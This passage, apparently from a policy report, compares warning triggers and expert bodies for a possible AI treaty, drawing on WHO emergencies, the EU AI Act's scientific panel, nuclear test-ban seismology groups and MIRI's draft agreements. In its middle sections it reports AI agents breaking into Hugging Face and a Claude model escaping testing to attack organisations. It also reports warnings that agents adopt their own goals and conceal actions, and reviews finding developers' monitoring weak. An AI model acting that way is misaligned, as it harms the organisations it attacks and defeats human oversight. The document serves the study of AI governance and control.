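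The committee's hesitation caused a week's delay, but governments lost much more time afterwards. WHO advised against restricting travel or trade, but the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Many other governments made few preparations until Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although the word then had no legal effect under the regulations. An independent panel that reviewed the response at the World Health Assembly's request described February 2020 as a lost month.

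Mpox, a viral disease long found in parts of Africa, began spreading widely in Europe and the Americas in 2022. The committee advised against declaring an emergency in June. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had gone against most of the committee. By then countries had reported more than 16,000 cases and five deaths. Opponents stressed that the disease was rarely fatal and largely confined to men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Tedros based his decision on how fast mpox had spread and on how poorly scientists understood its routes of transmission.

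Mpox cases peaked in August, and Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023. The fall in cases does not show who was right, because vaccination had already started and many people at risk had changed their behaviour. If the regulations had required a majority of the committee to agree, WHO would not have declared the mpox emergency in July, but it would probably still have declared the COVID-19 emergency on the day it did.

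### The 2024 amendments and the US rejection

Governments agreed on amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of that year's World Health Assembly, after the talks had nearly collapsed. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when a communicable disease needs a stronger international response and is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The Director-General decides whether an emergency has reached this level, again with the committee's advice. Negotiators also discussed but did not adopt a lower level of alert, which would have met the committee's complaint of January 2020. WHO's recommendations remain non-binding.

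The amendments took effect by tacit acceptance on 19 September 2025, a year after WHO notified governments. States that rejected them in time are not bound. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) notes that some states had already rejected a set of changes from 2022.

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the decision as a defence of American sovereignty, and Kennedy's department claimed that WHO would be able to order lockdowns, though the text gives it no such power. As with the UN's AI panel, the US government objected to an advisory body as if it could give orders, so keeping a trigger's consequences voluntary may not be enough to win American support. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and it is unclear how far the older version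 of the regulations still binds it. The 2027 World Health Assembly will review how the amended regulations are working, under a resolution published by WHO.

### Who sits on the EU's scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel on AI can raise an alarm on its own initiative, whereas WHO's emergency committee meets only when the Director-General convenes it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in universities, according to the European Commission. No country may have more than three members, and at least four fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The 11 members from elsewhere include two Americans and one Chinese national. Seán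 Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, chairs the panel, and Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, is a member.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The UN panel, by contrast, has members whose main jobs are at large technology companies.

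The EU panel is less independent of the regulator it is meant to alert. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, jointly runs the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

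### What a qualified alert can lead to

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the act's conditions for "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

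The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for it, but the panel does not have to prove the danger. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members, a majority of the full membership, must support the alert, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

After that, the only step the AI Office must take is to process the alert within two weeks and either launch measures or close it. The two weeks start when the alert is complete, so the AI Office can lengthen the process by asking for more information. It must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for company documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

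If the AI Office goes ahead, the European Commission has a choice of powers.

| The Commission may | Main condition | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | The request must be for information it needs to assess the company's compliance or the risk | Answer |
| Evaluate the model | The AI Office first consults a board of EU member states | Give access, including to source code if asked |
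| Designate the model as posing systemic risk | The model meets the act's criteria | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
| Request mitigation measures | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Carry them out |
| Request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate | Comply |

The Commission can fine a company that refuses a request under these powers up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Article 92* specifically mentions evaluations that follow an alert. Its *Article 93*, on measures, also lets a company offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, changed neither article in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

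The Commission can use all these powers without an alert. An alert mainly adds a deadline, and some embarrassment if the Commission does nothing, although the regulation does not clearly require anyone to publish the alert. The act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*) refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". This overstates their legal effect, because Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

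The panel also has limited access to evidence. If a third of the members agree, the panel can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company. The AI Office may refuse, and if it obtains the documents, only the three members assigned to the task can see them. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would then have to vote on confidential evidence they had not read. An AI treaty could avoid this by giving more members secure access, or by letting a smaller group that has seen the evidence issue the warning.

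### The panel's first months

The panel was only weeks old when it faced its first serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

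Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about the incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, and it has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, report whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

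The Commission mentioned no qualified alert in its account of the panel's November meeting, and none appears to have become public by early December. An alert would have added little, because the regulator already knew about the breaches and was using its powers. The panel helped by working out what to ask. On 6 December, Stanciuc relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January, while the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

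Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed. The act exempts research, and Constantin reported that lawyers argue this exemption covers a developer's testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the EU may have little power to respond to the panel's warning about a model until its developer releases it, which may be too late. The drafters of an AI treaty should make clear that a trigger covers models still in training or testing.

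The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also responded to the Hugging Face breach. In a brief on 21 September, it warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). This conclusion was more general and more alarming than anything in the EU's published questions, but no authority had a duty to respond to it.

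### How the two triggers compare

| | International Health Regulations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a first warning | One case of a listed disease, or two yes answers on the chart | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that a model meets the systemic-risk conditions |
| Deadline | 24 hours for the state to notify; none for declaring an emergency | None for the panel; two weeks for the AI Office |
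| Who must act | The affected state must notify WHO | The AI Office must process the alert |
| Who merely may act | The Director-General may declare an emergency, and other states may follow the recommendations | The panel may issue an alert, and the European Commission may investigate |
| Strongest consequence | Non-binding recommendations | Withdrawal of a model, backed by fines |

The strongest duty in the health regulations comes at the start of the process, when a government must report an outbreak. The EU's experts are never required to issue an alert, but the Commission can impose binding demands on a company at the end of the process. It can do so partly because member states have already given the EU power over companies in their market. An AI treaty between rival states would probably start with less of that power.

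Such a treaty could still borrow from both. It could give governments 24 hours to report an incident that met a simple test, and require a named authority to decide within two weeks of an expert body's warning and publish its reasons. Some draft AI agreements give experts more power and let them change a compute threshold in an emergency.

### False alarms and missed alarms

WHO declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza in April 2009 and a pandemic that June, but the disease proved milder than many had feared. The pandemic declaration did not legally oblige any state to buy vaccines, but some European governments had signed expensive vaccine contracts that took effect automatically once WHO made it. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people. WHO kept the names of most committee members secret during the pandemic, which made it harder to answer suspicions that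 drug companies had influenced them. An AI alert could have similar financial effects if insurers or government buyers wrote it into their contracts.

The official alarm over the West African Ebola epidemic came too late. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, but WHO Director-General Margaret Chan did not convene an emergency committee until August. She declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The International Health Regulations set no deadline for convening the committee, and the 2024 amendments did not add one.

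Governments may also report late because they expect other countries to punish them. South African scientists announced the discovery of the Covid-19 omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. A company that reports an escaped model could similarly face lawsuits and lose customers, while a competitor that hides one may suffer nothing. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by making penalties for concealment much heavier than those for an incident reported promptly.

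How readily experts should warn depends on the cost of a false alarm, *F*, and the cost of missing a real danger that a warning would have prevented, *M*. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, a warning is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). For example, if wrongly suspending a model costs $50 million and missing a real danger costs $5 billion, experts should warn once the probability passes about 1 per cent.

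A panel that warned whenever the probability was just above that level would be wrong almost every time, and governments would soon stop listening. The calculation leaves out this loss of credibility. It also leaves out who bears the losses. The developer would pay for a false alarm, while the public would bear most of the harm from a failure to warn, so developers have good reason to lobby for a high standard of proof.

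Experts could warn earlier if their warnings automatically triggered a less burdensome response. At first, a warning could require a developer only to preserve its records and answer questions within three days, which would do little harm if the experts were wrong. Suspending the model could require a separate decision based on stronger evidence, and the suspension could lapse unless the authority renewed it. The treaty could also let a third of the panel demand answers but require a majority to recommend suspension.

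## Building an expert working group into negotiations

Experts can help design a treaty while governments are still negotiating it, or before they start. The longest record of this comes from the effort to ban nuclear tests. Scientists from rival powers tried twice to agree on how to detect a secret explosion. The first attempt ended in deadlock within eighteen months. The second lasted twenty years and supplied much of the monitoring system in the 1996 test ban treaty.

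### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether anyone could verify a test ban. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that drifts around the world, but an underground one mainly produces seismic waves, which can look much like those of a small earthquake. Before committing to treaty talks, the two governments sent scientists to Geneva to find out whether a monitoring system was feasible.

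The conference ran from 1 July to 21 August. The West sent a single team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The American scientists had instructions to keep to technical matters, but the Soviet team included a senior diplomat.

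The experts had to bargain over the size of the network. The Americans described one with 650 stations that could monitor explosions down to 1 kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), and the Soviets wanted far fewer stations. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the British proposed 160 to 170 land stations, each with about ten seismic sensors. The experts agreed on that number, plus about ten ships. They estimated that the network could distinguish most earthquakes from explosions of 5 kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 unexplained events a year that might require on-site inspection. The day after the conference closed, President Eisenhower accepted its conclusions and offered to suspend American tests for a year once treaty talks began.

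### How new data split the experts

The estimate for underground explosions relied heavily on one American test, Rainier, in September 1957. In October 1958, just before the treaty talks opened, the United States set off several more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. Their seismic signals were weaker than the experts had expected. The first movement of the ground, which the experts had planned to use to tell explosions from earthquakes, was also harder to read. American seismologists concluded that the Geneva network would perform about as well at 20 kilotons as the conference had expected it to at 5.

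James Fisk, who had led the Western scientists in Geneva, told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The same notes record an argument that, if the talks had to fail, the United States would look much better if they failed over monitoring than over its demand to link a test ban to wider disarmament. The scientists had good reasons to revise their estimate, but the revision also suited opponents of a treaty in Washington. Soviet officials could suspect this without seeing the notes, and they refused to reopen the 1958 conclusions.

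In late November 1959, American, British and Soviet scientists met again as Technical Working Group 2. One of their tasks, according to the *Report of the Delegation of the United States* (1960), was to consider how instrument readings could help select unidentified events that might be nuclear explosions. This was not a purely scientific question, because the answer would affect how many inspections the Soviet Union had to accept on its territory.

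The group met for less than four weeks. *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone* reports that the Soviet scientists accepted proposals for better instruments but rejected the Hardtack II results and the American criteria for inspections. Brown, a physicist, wrote that the American criteria had already "stretched the technical situation" as far towards optimism as his delegation thought it could. Under more optimistic criteria, most small underground explosions might have passed for earthquakes. The delegations filed separate statements, and Eisenhower publicly blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts.

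In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because they doubted that seismologists could monitor such a ban. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next thirty years, and recordings of them showed that seismologists could monitor explosions much better than the early negotiators had believed. The experts had been too confident in 1958, when they had data from very few explosions, and governments then remained too pessimistic for decades. The two sides lacked a way to collect new data together and revise an estimate without either side losing face.

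### The Group of Scientific Experts

The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reports that its predecessor, the main disarmament forum in Geneva, decided on 22 July 1976 to set up what became known as the Group of Scientific Experts. Sweden had proposed the group, and Swedish scientists chaired it for the next twenty years. Most members were government-appointed seismologists. By 1984, experts from 30 states had taken part under its mandate at the time, as had the World Meteorological Organization. The group exchanged seismic measurements over that organization's weather data network.

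The group's mandate was to specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system and estimate what it could detect, but not to assess whether it would be adequate for verifying a treaty. That restriction probably explains much of why the group lasted. In 1959, a scientist who accepted a technical figure was also conceding something about inspections. After 1976, American and Soviet experts could agree that a network would detect an event of a certain size even while their governments disagreed about whether that was enough for verification. According to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic observatory whose scientists took part, the group issued consensus reports in 1978 and 1979 and recommended a global network of more than 50 high-quality stations.

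The group then tested its design in three trials.

| Trial | What participants did | What the group changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1984, two months | 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves, from 75 stations | It decided that countries should exchange full recordings as well |
| 1991, six weeks | 34 countries sent measurements and recordings from 60 stations to four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | It replaced the four centres with one, because reconciling their results was cumbersome |
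| From January 1995 | The main stations sent data continuously to one centre near Washington | Treaty negotiators adopted the basic design |

The group could run its trials on earthquakes, which happen every day, so governments could take part without revealing anything about their weapons. The trials also exposed faults that were not apparent on paper. Four data centres had seemed a fair arrangement between the blocs, but a trial showed how much work they would duplicate.

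Formal treaty negotiations began in January 1994. *GSETT 3* (1994), an article on the plans for the third trial, called it an "unprecedented global effort" to test the rapid collection of data under realistic conditions. Because the trial ran during the talks, delegates could see the network's output while they argued over the text.

The treaty's protocol lists 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send it on request. This closely follows the design of the third trial. The treaty also provides for 151 stations that monitor radioactive particles, low-frequency sound in the air and sound in the oceans, which other experts worked on during the negotiations. It also keeps the division between measurement and judgement. The international data centre reports events, but member states decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion,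 and an on-site inspection requires 30 votes in the 51-member Executive Council.

The Group of Scientific Experts worked for almost eighteen years before the Conference on Disarmament began to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group's work did not bring about the treaty, since negotiations began only after the Cold War had ended and the main nuclear powers wanted a ban. But once governments were ready, they had a tested network to work from and finished the text in under three years. The treaty is still not in force, though most of its monitoring stations are running, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

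### Who chooses the experts, and who pays them

Governments appointed everyone in the Group of Scientific Experts and could replace them at will. Permanent expert bodies use a range of other arrangements.

| Body | Who nominates and appoints | Who pays | Conflicts of interest | Do governments edit the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone technology panel | Governments nominate. The treaty's parties appoint the panel, and committee chairs choose most committee members | Employers or governments; a treaty fund pays travel for members from developing countries | Members publish yearly disclosures and may have to stand aside | No |
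| Stockholm review committee | Governments nominate and their conference appoints | Employers or governments, with similar travel support | Members declare their interests | No |
| Continental shelf commission | Governments nominate and elect | The nominating government | Members cannot join the subcommission for their own country's claim, or for one they advised on | No |
| Climate panel (IPCC) | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau elected by governments selects them | Authors are unpaid; a trust fund supports travel from developing countries | Authors make confidential disclosures to IPCC officials | Yes, they approve the main summaries line by line |

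Who pays an expert can affect their independence as much as who appoints them. Members of the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf are formally independent, but each relies on one government to cover their expenses and renominate them. A poor country may also be unable to afford to keep an expert in New York for months each year. Paying all members from a common fund would be fairer, although they would then depend on the governments that contribute to it.

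Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they can take out material they dislike. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, they edited a summary on reducing emissions to remove figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures remained in the full report, which fewer ministers read. Governments also elect the IPCC's chair, which gives them another way to apply pressure. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House whether it could have the chairman, Robert Watson, replaced. The following year the United States backed another candidate, who won.

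The rules for the ozone panel offer better protection. Members must act in a personal capacity, whoever nominated them, and the panel's reports must reflect minority views. The panel can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote, and the member can appeal to the treaty's parties. A government that dislikes a member's findings therefore cannot simply recall that person mid-term. The rules do not, however, remove members' ties to industry.

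### What METR learned from Anthropic's withheld material

Experts on frontier AI depend on evidence that developers hold. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had unusually good access to this evidence. Its work with Anthropic shows how much an outside group can learn, and what it may have to omit from its published findings.

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports with some passages removed. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of one risk, that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR reviewed the internal version of the section on this risk in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably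 low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training justified the same confidence, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Examples withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report could not have discovered this. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after the company's comments. But the reviewers had seen only the report itself, so they could not check it against the company's internal data.

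The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal, even within one autumn. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and the model itself for ten working days | Review and edit |
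| October: review of the misalignment section | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact; it did neither |
| November: assessment of how far AI speeds up research | The private report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The third row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Better access gave METR a firmer basis for its conclusions, but readers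 could check less of that basis.

For example, Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. Its public report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that it was "plausible" the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. If a treaty obligation had depended on that threshold, the difference between the public and private versions would have mattered to every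 party.

Outsiders with access to raw material can also catch simple mistakes. In a review of an earlier report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the company's conclusion, but only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

### How far governments could rely on such reviews

Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they could not. METR is small, Anthropic can end its access, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives its own criteria, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but these do not address friendships or the company's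 power to withdraw access.

METR's published criticisms are some evidence of independence, since a reviewer controlled by the company it was reviewing would have been unlikely to call that company's report far from adequate. But outsiders can't tell how much more critical METR might have been if its access had been guaranteed. A treaty could guarantee access, and this is probably the largest improvement it could make on voluntary arrangements.

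Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Even with better access, a panel's verdict may therefore rest on judgement that nobody else can examine, and Cotra argues that people cannot develop safety standards on that basis. This is a strong argument against asking a confidential panel whether a model is "safe". It applies much less to asking how many operations a developer used in training, because experts can publish the method and its error rate even if the company's records stay secret.

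### Choices for an AI working group

Governments should nominate a majority of the working group's members, because a report by people they trust is harder for them to dismiss. The rest could be safety researchers chosen by scientific academies, with no more than a few from any one country. Company engineers should answer the group's questions but not vote on its findings. Security officials can advise on theft and espionage in closed sessions, but they should not sign the scientific findings because they take instructions from their governments.

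**Mandate and deadlines.** Negotiators should ask the group specific technical questions, such as how reliably inspectors can find an undeclared training run above 10²⁶ FLOP using chip records, electricity data and site visits. They should not ask it whether an AI treaty is verifiable, because the answer depends on how much cheating governments will tolerate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a similar approach to company assessments, with developers making specific safety claims and evaluators trying to verify or falsify them. The group might have 90 days for a first report and six months for a trial, and be required to publish what it has by the deadline even if the work is incomplete.

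For the trial, data centres in several countries could run harmless training jobs, declaring some and hiding others from the experts. If the experts found 18 of 20 hidden jobs and wrongly accused 3 of 100 ordinary data centres, negotiators would have a rough estimate of the experts' accuracy to debate. They would need to allow for the fact that a government determined to cheat would hide a real run more carefully. Revising an estimate was awkward for both sides in 1959, and repeating the trial every year would make such revisions normal.

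The Group of Scientific Experts worked by consensus, which suited a long project but would let one government delay an urgent report. An AI group could adopt findings by a two-thirds vote and publish any dissent alongside them. Dissenters should have to identify the data or method they dispute and describe a test that could change their minds. This rule might not have swayed the Soviet scientists in 1959, but it would have helped other governments tell a scientific objection from a political one.

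**Access to models and data.** The United States is unlikely to let Chinese experts handle an unreleased American model, and China would be just as cautious with its own. A national testing institute could instead run tests written by the whole group while members from other countries watch the results in a secure room. To check the institute's competence, the group could have it run the same tests on a model with public weights and compare its results with other members' results. A government could still present a weaker model than the one its company uses, so inspectors would need a way to confirm which model they were testing.

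Recent agreements between companies and evaluators contain some useful terms on publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules under which Apollo Research is assessing OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

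A treaty group should keep the first and last of these rules and let a neutral official, rather than the company, decide disputed redactions. It could also give negotiating governments, its main readers, a fuller confidential version so that they could question the evidence even if the public could not. Both versions should leave out trade secrets that did not affect a finding.

Members of the working group should serve fixed terms. The group could dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote for leaking secrets, hiding a conflict of interest or repeatedly missing meetings. The member could appeal, as on the ozone panel. A government should be able to decline to renominate a member, but not to withdraw one during an investigation.

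Government-nominated experts will sometimes protect national positions. Fully independent scientists face much less pressure to do so, but governments can ignore them more easily and are less likely to trust them with secrets. The nuclear case suggests using government-nominated experts to design and test methods, because they can produce a common result on that work even when they disagree about policy. The same experts would face intense pressure from their home countries if they had to decide whether a particular country's model is dangerous. Members not nominated by any government are better suited to that task, provided the treaty guarantees them access.

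## Draft AI agreements that let a technical body change the rules

An expert group advising on an AI treaty could start from several existing drafts, all written by researchers rather than governments. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) until it can be done safely. Their draft lets a technical body change compute thresholds, and gives the United States and China a veto over the body's actions.

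### What the technical body could do

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others. The Council would appoint a Director-General for a four-year term to run the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, monitor training and test models.

| Training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
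| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited, with the same exceptions |

These limits are much tighter than the invented treaty's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

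The technical body could change the thresholds and the size of cluster that needs monitoring. It would also keep a list of permitted training techniques, and training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those techniques. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the body could pause a single run or a whole class of runs until it judged them safe. It would decide which research to monitor and which to ban, and could make exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

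These powers come close to the "decide" step of the scale, except that each Council member can veto any of the technical body's decisions. The text is ambiguous about routine changes, since one clause has the body "propose" changes and another lets it "modify" thresholds. In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe decisions as subject to a possible veto, which suggests that a routine change stands unless a member objects. But the draft sets no deadline for a veto, so a developer could not be sure that a new threshold was final.

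### One veto and the 30-day limit

The Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council, which decides by consensus, approved its continuation.

Suppose tests show that models trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP have become dangerous, and on 1 March the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³. China approves the change, but the United States does not. At the end of the month the threshold returns to 10²⁴, although nobody has shown that the danger has passed. It would also return to 10²⁴ if the two governments ran out of time.

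The consensus rule protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits, as Scher and colleagues say, but it makes tightening them just as hard, and a fixed compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve.

The lapse would do less harm than it first appears, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. China could still refuse each American run above 10²³, and the United States could retaliate. A long dispute would stop medium-sized training everywhere the agreement applied.

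Inspectors do not monitor training below 10²² FLOP. If the Director-General lowered the monitoring threshold to 10²¹, or cut the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to 8, one veto would be enough to reverse the change, and developers could again carry out the affected activity without inspection or approval. These are the changes that would be most needed if small-scale training became dangerous.

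An emergency threshold ends if the Council does nothing, but the technical body could partly avoid this time limit by using a pause order instead. An order pausing all runs between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have no expiry date, though either government could veto it. The draft also doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same emergency change on the 31st day. It would be better to settle this openly, for example by letting one Council member's support extend a tightening to 90 days while the technical body publishes its test results.

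Emergency powers also do not cover the use of existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues doubted that running such models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Anthropic's central estimate is now that AI has nearly doubled the pace of AI progress, which makes that doubt harder to justify.

The Council's consensus rule also applies to appointments and inspections. Either government could leave the Director-General's post empty, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body, or block a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Scher and colleagues say the Council emulates the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Board of Governors. They presumably mean the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has 35 members, none with a veto.

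### The fifteen-member council on the book's website

Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". They use the same compute thresholds as the November draft but spread power among many more governments.

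Under *Article III* of this version, the council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by a conference of all the parties. The Director-General can again make urgent changes for 30 days. The council then tries to reach consensus on keeping them. If it has not done so within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides.

| Council's response to an emergency tightening | Two-member council | Fifteen-member council |
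|---|---|---|
| All members approve | Stays | Stays |
| China approves, the United States objects | Lapses | Stays if a majority approves |
| The United States and China both object | Lapses | Stays if a majority approves |
| The council never votes | Lapses | Lapses |

The council needs ten members for a quorum. If only ten attended, six could keep a tighter limit in force even if both the United States and China opposed it. But six members could also prevent a vote by staying away, and the change would then lapse.

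Members might also have little evidence for judging a revision. Under *Article XIII*, the agency's tests of models inform any change to the thresholds, but the agency can decide not to give governments even a summary of the results. If it does provide one, 24 hours gives a foreign ministry little time to question it.

Majority voting removes the single veto but creates a serious political problem, because six governments, perhaps none of them with a frontier developer, could halt American companies' training after a day's debate. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule is much stricter, and its parties appear never to have used it to adjust a limit. The two-member version is probably closer to what the United States and China might sign, but the fifteen-member version is more likely to respond to a warning.

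The two versions have opposite defaults for individual training runs. In the website version, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP counts as approved if the agency does not reply within 30days. The agency can extend this period any number of times by giving notice, so it could always prevent automatic approval, but if it had too few staff to respond, runs would be approved without review. Under the November draft, a run cannot start until the inspectors approve it in writing.

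### Conflicts in the amendment clauses

*Article XIV* of the website version contains two rules for amending the main text. Under paragraph 4, an amendment needs every party's acceptance. Under paragraph 5, a proposal that the council recommends counts as approved if no party rejects it within 90 days.

Suppose the treaty has 150 parties and the council recommends an amendment, which 120 parties accept while 30 never reply. The amendment fails under paragraph 4, because 30 parties have not accepted it, but passes under paragraph 5. A lawyer could reconcile the two by reading paragraph 5 as a shortcut for proposals the council supports, though the text does not say so. The 90-day rule resembles the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention but lacks that treaty's fallback of a decision by the full conference, so one rejection would apparently defeat the amendment.

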